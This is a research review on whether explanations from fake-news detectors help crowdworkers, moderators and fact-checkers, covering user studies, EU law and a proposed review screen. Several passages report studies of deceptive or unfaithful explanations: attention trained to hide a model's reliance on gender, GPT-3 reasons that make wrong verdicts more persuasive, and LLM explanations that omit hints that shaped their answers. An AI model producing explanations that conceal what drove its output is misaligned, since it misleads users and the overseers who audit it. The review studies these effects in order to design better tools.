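Statements of accuracy also persuaded people indiscriminately. People followed the labels more when the display claimed an accuracy of only 50% than when it gave no figure. Adding that the classifier "is correct 5 out of 10 times" reduced how often people followed the labels by about ten percentage points. A display that warns about errors should probably use counts like these.

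### Keyword highlights on a news-sharing site

In *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection*, Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested explanations from four models trained on Snopes verdicts and related articles. They recruited 220 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept the data from 201. Participants worked through a queue of headlines, half of them fake, until they had shared 12 as true. They could also report a headline as fake or skip it. The researchers arranged the queue so that one prediction in four was wrong.

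One group had no assistant. Another could open a prediction with a confidence score. Three more groups could also see explanations: keywords highlighted by attention weight, charts and key sentences showing which articles and sources most influenced the prediction, or all of these.

Without an assistant, 68.4% of the headlines people shared were true. With an assistant that gave all the explanations, 75.1% were true, a difference of borderline significance. The explanations did not significantly improve on the prediction alone. Sharing only headlines that the assistant labelled true would also have given 75%. Mohseni and colleagues didn't report this percentage for the group that saw only the keyword and attention display.

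They did report how often each group agreed with the assistant, and how accurate people thought it was:

| Group | Agreement with the assistant | Estimated accuracy (actual: 75%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | About 70% | 53.1% |
| Keyword highlights | 51% | 45.6% |
| Article and source charts | About 70% | 58.7% |
| All explanations | About 70% | 50.4% |

Every group already underestimated the assistant, and the highlights moved the average estimate further from the truth. Mohseni and colleagues nevertheless interpret the low agreement in the highlights group as a success, because they think people saw that the assistant relied on keywords and appropriately avoided overtrusting it.

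The agreement rate also doesn't separate right predictions from wrong ones. If people handled right and wrong predictions in the same proportions as the queue, they could have reached 51% agreement whether they rejected every wrong prediction or accepted them all. The rate seems to count a headline as agreement only if the person had opened the prediction, and the highlights group opened fewer predictions than the group with all explanations. Some of the headlines not counted as agreement may therefore be ones where the person never looked at the prediction.

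Written comments show that the highlights taught people something about the models. In the highlights group, 63.5% mentioned the importance of keywords, compared with 17.9% of those who saw only predictions. Yet the highlights group correctly guessed the assistant's next prediction only 54.7% of the time, the lowest rate of the four groups.

### Written reasons for a wrong answer

Two further experiments used prose instead of highlights. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowdworkers judge 20 claims each. The claims were written to fool people, and half were true. For each claim, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) received ten Wikipedia passages and wrote a short paragraph with a verdict, which was right 78% of the time.

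The table divides the claims by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right. Each display had 16 participants.

| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

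Over all claims, people were about equally accurate with the explanation (74%) and with the passages (73%), but the explanation took them about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. When the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people who read nothing (last column). They often found it convincing because it quoted the passages, even when it misused them.

Showing people arguments for both sides instead of a single explanation raised their accuracy by 21 points when the single explanation was wrong, but lowered it by 14 points when it was right. At those rates, two-sided arguments would improve overall accuracy only if the single explanation were right less than 60% of the time. A platform might still prefer them if missed errors were especially harmful.

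Si and colleagues had no group that saw only ChatGPT's verdict, so the 35% could come from the verdict, the reasons or both. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) included a verdict-only group. Each of 589 people rated 20 headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw feedback from an AI, and could then revise their rating. Some saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3. "Deceptive" feedback gave the wrong verdict, with or without a reason for it.

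| Headline | Effect of a wrong verdict alone | Further effect of adding a reason |
|---|---|---|
| False, but called true | +0.71 | +0.32 |
| True, but called false | −1.72 | −0.72 |

The effects are changes in belief on the five-point scale. The verdict alone caused most of the harmful change in belief, and adding the reason increased that change by more than 40% in both cases. This is good evidence that a prose explanation can make a wrong label more persuasive. However, the researchers had filtered the explanations for relevance and quality, so a detector's unfiltered output might persuade fewer people.

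They also found that deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, which is the finding in their title. This may be partly because someone who already doubts a false headline can't lower their rating of it much after reading an honest explanation of why it's false, but can raise it a lot after reading a deceptive explanation of why it's supposedly true.

Scoring well on a test of reflective thinking did not significantly protect people from deceptive explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic were somewhat more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation.

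### Prose and highlights on the same labels

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared the two formats directly, though on a different task. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4 supplied the labels, the written reasons and the highlighted phrases, and the researchers fixed its accuracy at 80%. Everyone used every display. These are averages over the two groups, calculated from their published rates:

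| Display | Correct where GPT-4 was right | Correct where GPT-4 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 47% |
| Label | 83% | 29% |
| Label and highlights | 85% | 28% |
| Label and prose | 86% | 23% |
| Label, highlights and prose | 88% | 22% |

Prose explanations significantly increased overreliance and reduced underreliance, much as highlights do in the invented case. In the study, highlights had no significant effect on either, and neither format significantly improved overall accuracy. Most of the harm came from the label alone, which cut the share of errors people avoided from 47% to 29%.

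People also spent nearly twice as long on each item when it had highlights, so haste alone can't explain why they didn't catch more errors. Chen and colleagues made the first five labels in each display correct to keep people from losing confidence, which may have encouraged overreliance throughout. GPT-4 chose the highlighted phrases when prompted, so they may not show what determined its label.

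An explanation is more likely to expose an error if it makes the answer easier to check. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced overreliance when they were easy to understand. People also used the explanations more when they were rewarded for accuracy. Highlighting a single word like "breaking" doesn't make a label easier to check.

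*Show me the evidence* also suggests that access to evidence matters. Of its 208 participants, 64% opened both of the source documents behind the AI's verdict for every claim. Participants used 36% of the wrong verdicts and 73% of the right ones, and written explanations made no significant difference to either rate. But participants who didn't use a verdict only had to choose "do more research", which takes less conviction than overturning it. Every group also had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents reduced overreliance.

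### Can a nonsensical highlight warn the reader?

If a detector labels a post "fake" and highlights "the" and "of" as influential words, reviewers have reason to doubt the label. Designers might hope that such highlights will help reviewers catch wrong labels, even if ordinary highlights don't.

Overturning labels because their highlights look absurd works only if absurd highlights are more common on wrong labels than on right ones. Suppose that, in the invented case, highlights look absurd on 12 of the 20 wrong labels and 8 of the 80 right ones. A reviewer who overturns only those labels catches 12 errors and makes 84 correct decisions. If absurd highlights are equally common on both, say 30%, the reviewer catches 6 errors but rejects 24 right labels, and correct decisions fall to 62.

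Detectors can easily produce the second pattern. A model that has learned a shortcut will often be right for a bad reason, and a poor highlighting method will produce odd highlights whatever the label. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (2020) notes that poor explanations make people think a model is less accurate, whatever its actual accuracy. The keyword highlights in the experiment by Mohseni and colleagues may have had this effect.

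Readers also have to notice when an explanation makes no sense, which is easier when it is written in prose. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. For example, one explanation called a claim false and then gave facts that supported the claim. Danry and colleagues found that deceptive reasons for believing false headlines were less persuasive when they didn't logically support the verdict, but found no significant difference for true headlines. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies than when there was no explanation.

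A few highlighted words contain no argument, so readers can't find a contradiction in them. Readers can also supply their own reason for the label, which may be why Lai and Tan found that even random highlights made people follow labels more.

Highlights don't help people catch a wrong label when they look plausible but don't show which words the model relied on. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent model to tell physicians from surgeons by their biographies. They selected the data so that gender helped predict the answer, then trained other versions to put little attention on words such as "Ms." and "he". Three graduate students looked at 50 predictions from each version, with words highlighted according to the attention the model gave them.

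| Attention shown | Predictions judged to depend on gender | Trust in the highlights (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 3.00 |
| Trained to avoid gender words | 0% | 2.67 |
| Trained to differ as much as possible from the ordinary weights | 0% | 1.00 |

All three versions were about 96% accurate and relied on gender. In the second row, the highlights fell on reasonable words such as "medicine", and readers trusted them almost as much as the original highlights, which looked faithful. In the third row, most of the attention usually went to one uninformative word. Readers saw that these highlights were useless, but still had no way to discover that the model relied on gender.

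Three readers is a very small sample, although they agreed almost perfectly. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, also found that misleading explanations could lead domain experts to trust a problematic model.

Highlights can mislead even when nobody intends them to. Recurrent layers, which dEFEND and GCAN use, mix information between words, so a highlighted word that looks sensible can carry the influence of another that would have alarmed the reader. When Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on gender pronouns to zero in a recurrent model trained to identify gender, the model still classified over 99% of biographies correctly. Reviewers can't find this fault by looking harder, so developers need to run removal tests before anyone sees the highlights.

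### Sending corrections back to the model

When a reviewer overturns a wrong label, the developers can add the post and its corrected label to the training data. But if reviewers rely too much on the detector, some of its mistakes will enter that data too. In the invented case, using the reviewers' decisions as training labels would introduce 18 errors per 100 posts without highlights, 10 of them repeating the detector's mistakes. With highlights, it would introduce 17.2 errors, 14 of them repeating the detector's mistakes. Retraining on the decisions made with highlights would therefore reinforce more of the detector's mistakes, even though those decisions contain slightly fewer errors overall. Having some reviewers judge a random sample without seeing the detector's label would reduce this problem.

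Correcting labels also can't fix a detector that gives the right label for a bad reason, but reviewers can reject the highlighted words instead. According to the survey *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021), most systems that use feedback on explanations to improve text classifiers have people mark which highlighted words are relevant, and some let them adjust the words' scores. In *XMD* (2022), users click a word to raise or lower its importance, either in one text or in a ranked list for the whole task. XMD shows individual texts only if the model has labelled them correctly, so feedback on those texts concerns only the model's reasons.

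Developers can then retrain the detector with a penalty for relying on the rejected words. One common form is

$$L = -\log p(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{i \in M} \phi_i(x)^2$$

Training minimizes $L$. The first term falls as the detector gives the correct label $y$ a higher probability. The second term is a penalty equal to the sum of the squared attribution scores $\phi_i$ of the words in $M$, the set that reviewers rejected, multiplied by $\lambda$, which sets the penalty's strength. If "pipeline" has a score of 1.5 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the word adds 0.225 to the penalty. Halving the score cuts this to 0.056.

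The choice of score is critical. Pruthi and colleagues produced their deceptive highlights with a very similar penalty, applied to the attention weights $a_i$:

$$-\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{i \in M} a_i\Big)$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the share of attention on gender words fell from 50.3% to 0.08%, while accuracy stayed at 96.4%. A model trained without gender words reached only 93.3%, so the penalised model's predictions must still have depended on them. A well-meaning team that penalised attention on "pipeline" could likewise remove the word from the highlights without removing its influence on the label.

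*FIND* (2020) shows people word clouds for the features a text classifier has learned and lets them disable the irrelevant ones, so they judge features rather than single predictions. Disabling a feature removes its contribution directly instead of discouraging it. Three experiments with human participants showed that this can improve classifiers and reduce problems inherited from their training data. The result is encouraging for faults that affect many texts, but *FIND* and *XMD* both handle only text. For account highlights, the equivalent would be rejecting a trait, such as a low follower count, rather than a particular person.

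Reviewers can also be wrong about what the detector should ignore, since a useful cue may look odd. Collecting rejected words from several people and testing whether they were right is safer. The team can retrain one copy of the detector using only the corrected labels and another using the rejected words as well, then compare the two on events neither has seen. It should also delete the rejected words from those posts and check whether the second copy's output changes. If it does, that copy still relies on the words but no longer highlights them, so reviewers can't see the clue that led them to the fault.

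## What professional moderators and fact-checkers gain

Most participants in the experiments with highlights were crowdworkers who judged a few dozen posts at most. Professional moderators decide in seconds whether a post breaks rules they know well, so they need explanations they can read quickly. Fact-checkers need material they can check, because they research a claim at length and then publish their reasons.

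### Tagged phrases on Snapchat

*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) timed 25 professional moderators from Snapchat as they judged whether posts broke the rules on hate speech. Each moderator judged 2,400 posts, 800 with each of three displays. The first showed only the post, and the second added the general wording of the rule it supposedly broke. The third tagged phrases in the post with their role in the violation. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, it tagged "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

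The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post out of an average of 18.14, or 7.4%, while the rule text saved no time. Over eight hours of continuous reviewing, the tags would save about 35 minutes.

| Compared with the post alone | Change in time per post | Moderators significantly faster | Moderators significantly slower | Moderators who used it consistently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule text | +0.02 seconds | 5 of 25 | 7 of 25 | 8% |
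| Tagged phrases | −1.34 seconds | 9 of 25 | 3 of 25 | 60% |

In a survey afterwards, 84% of the moderators preferred the tags. The tags slowed down three moderators, all of whom had seen the tags first, while they were still getting used to unfamiliar posts. Slightly more moderators started with the tags than with either other display, so the order probably didn't create the time saving. The statistical model allows for differences in moderators' basic speed but not in how much time the tags save them, so it probably overstates how certain the saving is for other moderators.

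Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy. However, 90% of the posts broke the rules, so a moderator who always answered "violation" would have scored 90%. When they saw only the post, the moderators scored between 73% and 92%. The answers counted as correct came from crowdsourced annotations, which may be less reliable than the moderators' own judgement.

Calabrese and colleagues took the tags from human annotations and planted errors in a fifth of the posts. Half of these posts did break the rules but had a wrong explanation, so a moderator who trusted it would still have made the right decision. Overreliance could only show up in the other half, 80 harmless posts per display. Accuracy on those posts didn't change significantly either, which is encouraging after the results with crowdworkers.

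No available model could have produced tags this good. The best one had an F1 score of 53%, and the researchers did not use it because its frequent errors would have hidden any benefit of correct explanations. Some moderators complained about inaccurate tags even at the planted error rate. The 7.4% is therefore an estimate of what very good tags can save.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to misinformation. Hate speech is usually visible in the words of a post, so a tag can mark the violation itself. "Strict isolation" in the Ebola tweet reads the same whether the story is true or false. A tag could mark it as a claim to check, but the moderator would still need outside facts. The Snapchat result is better evidence for such tags than for colouring influential words, because the tags showed moderators what role each phrase played.

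### What fact-checkers ask for

Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, interviewed ten fact-checking professionals with two to 12 years of experience for about an hour each. Three worked in Poland and the others in Ukraine, Argentina, the United States, Ireland, Zimbabwe, Nigeria and India. Interviews in English with ten volunteers can show what fact-checkers need, but not how common each need is. Hrckova, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomation, Not Automation*, surveyed fact-checkers from 20 European countries and interviewed some in Central Europe. They also attribute fact-checkers' scepticism about full automation partly to designers' neglect of fact-checkers' needs.

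Most of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed didn't care how a tool worked if it only suggested claims to check, since a bad suggestion does little harm. One Nigerian journalist had worked out for himself that his tool tended to pick claims with superlatives and figures. A faithful word highlight could have confirmed this.

They wanted much more from a tool that gives a verdict:

- **The reasoning path.** Fact-checkers publish their steps so that readers can repeat them. Some even avoid paid tools because readers couldn't use them.
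- **Specific evidence.** They open each source to check that it supports the verdict, and they prefer primary sources such as court documents, official data and original footage.
- **The reasons for uncertainty.** One asked what the difference between 65 and 74 confidence meant. Another said a bare percentage would make him more sceptical, but he would welcome a specific warning, such as that a source's author had often had papers retracted.
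- **Gaps.** When the evidence is missing, they contact officials or academics, so they need to know what the tool failed to find.

Highlights can supply only a small part of this, even if they have passed a removal test:

| Need | Highlighted words | Highlighted accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning path | Which words affected the label, but no steps from evidence to verdict | Which accounts affected the label, but no steps from evidence to verdict |
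| Specific evidence | A claim to look up, if the highlight falls on one | A possible lead to the original source |
| Reasons for uncertainty | Whether the label depends on a single word | Whether the label depends on who shared the post |
| Gaps | Nothing | Nothing |

The interviews do describe one situation where a highlight would help directly. A Polish fact-checker wanted a video tool to mark the seconds where it detected manipulation, so she could show readers the flaw. This would work for the same reason as the hate speech tags, because the evidence is in the item itself, whereas most factual claims have to be checked against evidence found elsewhere.

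Seven of the ten also wanted to know where a tool came from, especially what data it was trained on. Developers could easily add a short note listing the languages, years and fact-checking sites the labels came from. A link to a technical paper would not replace this note. One journalist received a 20-page paper on deep learning with her tool and had "no idea what that means".

The group disagreed about faithfulness. Three wanted explanations that they and their readers could easily follow, even if the tool worked differently. Another worried that such a tool might be "hallucinating the methodology". This worry seems justified for anyone who publishes the explanation, since readers who repeated the steps would be checking a procedure the tool never used.

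### Journalists' ratings of an explained system

*Explainable Automatic Fact-Checking for Journalists Augmentation in the Wild* (Altoe, Pinto and Pinto, 2025) presents a system that shows many of the intermediate steps fact-checkers ask to see. A language model turns a claim into ten yes-or-no questions, five that assume the claim is true and five that assume it's false. The system searches the web for each question, summarises up to ten pages, and answers "yes", "no" or "unverified". A small classifier turns the answers into a verdict, and a language model then writes an article explaining the verdict.

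The ten answers explain the verdict more faithfully than the article does, because the classifier receives only the number of answers of each type in each set of five. Anyone can see exactly what went into the verdict. One weakness is that a trivial question counts as much as a decisive one. The article may present one question as the reason for the verdict, although the classifier isn't given which answer belongs to which question.

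Altoe and colleagues recruited 103 journalists through the research platform Prolific, 93% of whom had fact-checking experience. The journalists rated the system's process and output for five claims, and 93% rated the trustworthiness of the process as at least adequate. Some still worried about bias and how the system chose its sources.

The journalists rated the system's summary at least as credible and rigorous as a human fact-checker's in 81% of evaluations, but found that the two agreed on the facts in only 67%. If both figures cover the same evaluations, the journalists rated the system's summary as equally or more credible in at least 14% of them even though its facts differed from the fact-checker's, so a fluent summary can impress professionals too.

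The study collected only ratings, so it didn't measure whether the journalists reached better verdicts or worked faster with the system. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which written explanations helped laypeople, but not journalists, identify false information. The system took 15 to 16 minutes per claim on a laptop, which might suit a fact-checker but not a moderator with 18 seconds per post.

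### Written explanations based on retrieved evidence

A more recent system, G-Defense, works in a similar way but has a language model argue both sides. *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* describes four steps:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into smaller claims and notes which ones depend on others.
2. For each smaller claim, the system finds the five most similar sentences in retrieved reports. GPT-3.5 then writes one argument that the smaller claim is true and another that it's false.
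3. A smaller language model, trained on labelled claims, reads all the arguments and chooses the label.
4. GPT-3.5 receives this label, judges each smaller claim in the light of it, and writes a summary. The system removes the arguments that don't fit those judgements.

One test claim was that Congress passed the 22nd Amendment to make sure President Franklin D. Roosevelt did not get re-elected. G-Defense labelled it "half" true. According to the explanation, Congress did pass the amendment, but in 1947, after Roosevelt's death in 1945. A reader can look up both dates, which highlighting words in the claim could not have supplied.

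The labels are still often wrong. The average F1 score was 64.3% on claims with three possible labels and 31.6% on claims with six. Removing the retrieved reports lowered the three-label score by about ten points, so the reports help overall, but this result doesn't show which sentence affected the label of any particular claim.

The final summary is weak evidence of how G-Defense reached its label, because GPT-3.5 writes it after a different model has chosen the label. GPT-3.5 has no access to that model's calculations and has to justify the label even when it is wrong. The paper argues that the verdicts on the smaller claims remain useful in such cases, but GPT-3.5 bases those verdicts partly on the same wrong label. Removing the losing arguments also hides text that the labelling model received. Some arguments don't support the side they were written for; for example, the one meant to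 show that the amendment targeted Roosevelt contains the opposite claim.

The paper's tests of explanation quality don't measure faithfulness, which is whether an explanation reflects how the classifier reached its verdict. GPT-3.5 rated how misleading, informative, sound and readable the explanations were, and five adults did the same for 30 claims. The adults also judged claims more accurately with explanations than without. But the paper counts an explanation as "misleading" if it disagrees with the true label, so an explanation that accurately showed why the classifier made a mistake would score badly. Removing the smaller claims and their arguments to see whether the verdict changes would be a better test of faithfulness.

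There is more research on models that explain their own answers, and the results are mixed. *Faithful or Fabricated* (2026) summarises studies in which models' explanations often left out hidden hints that had influenced their answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that a model writing an explanation has no special access to how it reached its answer. It also argues that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable, partly because the same model can give different answers and explanations each time it runs.

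*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models predicted another model's behaviour better after reading its explanations. Their accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the best explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This is good evidence that such explanations contain some true information about the model. According to work cited in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025), the amount depends heavily on the model, the task and the form of explanation.

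The positive results don't apply to G-Defense, where one model generates the explanation for another's decision. Fact-checkers can best use these explanations as research notes on the claim, checking each source. Word highlights that have passed a removal test are better evidence of what a detector used, but they help much less in deciding whether a claim is true.

### What EU law requires platforms to explain

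Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform that removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, because content is illegal or breaks its terms must give the person affected a "clear and specific statement of reasons" (Prighter, *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). Logora's *Statement of reasons* lists what the statement must contain: the decision, the law or rule behind it, the facts the platform relied on, whether it used automation to detect the content or decide the case, and how to challenge the decision.

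A detector's "fake" label therefore isn't a sufficient reason. False claims aren't automatically illegal, so the platform has to name a rule that the post broke. Highlighting "breaking" and "strict" wouldn't provide much of a factual basis either. A statement about the Ebola tweet would have to address what the hospital did, and anyone preparing it would have had a chance to notice that the tweet was accurate.

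The duty applies only to people whose content or account the platform restricts. Someone who only appears in a list of highlighted accounts would not receive a statement and might never learn of the list. The wording also seems to exclude warning labels that leave a post's visibility unchanged. It clearly covers demotion. The DSA text from the Council of the EU includes demotion in its definition of content moderation, whether or not the process is automated.

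People can also complain about a decision. Article 20 (reproduced by Prighter) requires platforms to give a reasoned reply and to decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, not solely by automated means. Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that this seems to let staff supervise the process without examining every complaint. If so, a platform could comply even if nobody had looked at a particular user's post.

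### Who reviews misinformation now

Calabrese and colleagues describe how platforms usually divide moderation work. Automated systems immediately remove posts they flag with high confidence, while trained staff review less certain cases, users' reports and appeals. The role of outside fact-checkers varies by platform and country, and is shrinking at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

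Meta gave up professional fact-checking in the United States in 2025 and adopted Community Notes, a system that X also uses. Yaktu's *Meta teste les notes d’utilisateurs dans 16 pays d’Amérique latine* (2026) explains that volunteers write notes under misleading posts, usually with sources. A note appears once enough contributors with differing views have rated it useful.

In September 2026, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, where it intends to replace fact-checkers with the notes but has set no date. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that the board Meta funds to review its moderation objected to the plan, partly because the notes often rely on fact-checkers' work.

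The volunteers who write Community Notes don't cover the same posts as fact-checkers. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025 had a note, compared with 20.5% of those on X. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many US posts per day as it did under the fact-checking programme. Both can be true if volunteers mostly write about other claims.

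A detector could direct volunteers who write fact-checking notes to widely shared claims that have no note. The volunteers would then need sources that convince people who disagree with them, and highlighted words can't provide those sources. None of the experiments with highlights recruited such volunteers.

### A review screen

The following screen, which uses the Ebola tweet as an example, is for a moderator deciding whether a suspected post breaks a platform's misinformation rules. It shows information about the claim before information about the detector. Nobody has tested the whole combination, so a platform should first compare it with a screen that shows only the post and the label.

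1. **The full post, its date and the posts around it.** The Snapchat moderators said they still had to read the whole post for context, even with good tags.

2. **One or two phrases, tagged by role.** The screen could tag "patient at risk for ebola" as "claim to check" and the hospital's name as "possible source". Tags with roles saved time on Snapchat, while general rule text did not. The platform needs to measure the tags' accuracy first, because the saving came from mostly correct ones.

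3. **Two or three sources, with the relevant passage and date.** Primary sources should come first, followed by the search terms and a line on what the search didn't find. These are the details that fact-checkers asked for. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, source passages also served people better than ChatGPT's explanation when it was wrong. For the tweet, the public radio report that the hospital had isolated a patient would appear here.

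4. **Written arguments for both sides, but only in cases where a missed error would be serious.** In that experiment, they helped only when the single explanation was wrong. Each sentence should link to a source passage. The screen should keep the losing argument, which G-Defense removes.

5. **The detector's label, with its record in counts.** "Right on 7 of the last 10 posts with this label" is easier to interpret than "70% confidence", and counts made people more cautious in Lai and Tan's experiment. The figure should come from recent posts that people judged without seeing the label. For a random sample of posts, the screen should hide the label until the moderator has decided, so that the platform can measure its influence.

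6. **A closed panel with the words that affected the label.** It should include only highlights from a method that has passed removal tests on this detector, each with its measured effect. "Deleting 'strict' lowers the score for 'fake'" is a safer description than "suspicious word". The panel stays closed by default because highlights haven't reliably helped people catch wrong labels, but staff can open it to investigate an appeal or a suspected shortcut.

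7. **Traits of the spreading accounts, in the same panel.** The screen should name nobody. Account highlights are still untested, so it should leave this part out until they have passed their own removal test.

8. **Four possible decisions.** The moderator can choose "breaks a rule", "doesn't break a rule", "send to a fact-checker" or "not enough evidence". Several fact-checkers described claims that they could neither confirm nor refute, and two buttons would force the moderator to guess. If the post breaks a rule, the moderator selects the rule and the supporting facts. The screen then uses them to draft the statement that the DSA requires, including whether a detector flagged the post.

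9. **Test posts with known answers, mixed into the queue.** Some should have deliberately wrong labels, in both directions. The platform can then track overreliance, underreliance and review time. Harmless posts need to be common enough that answering "violation" every time would produce a visibly poor score.
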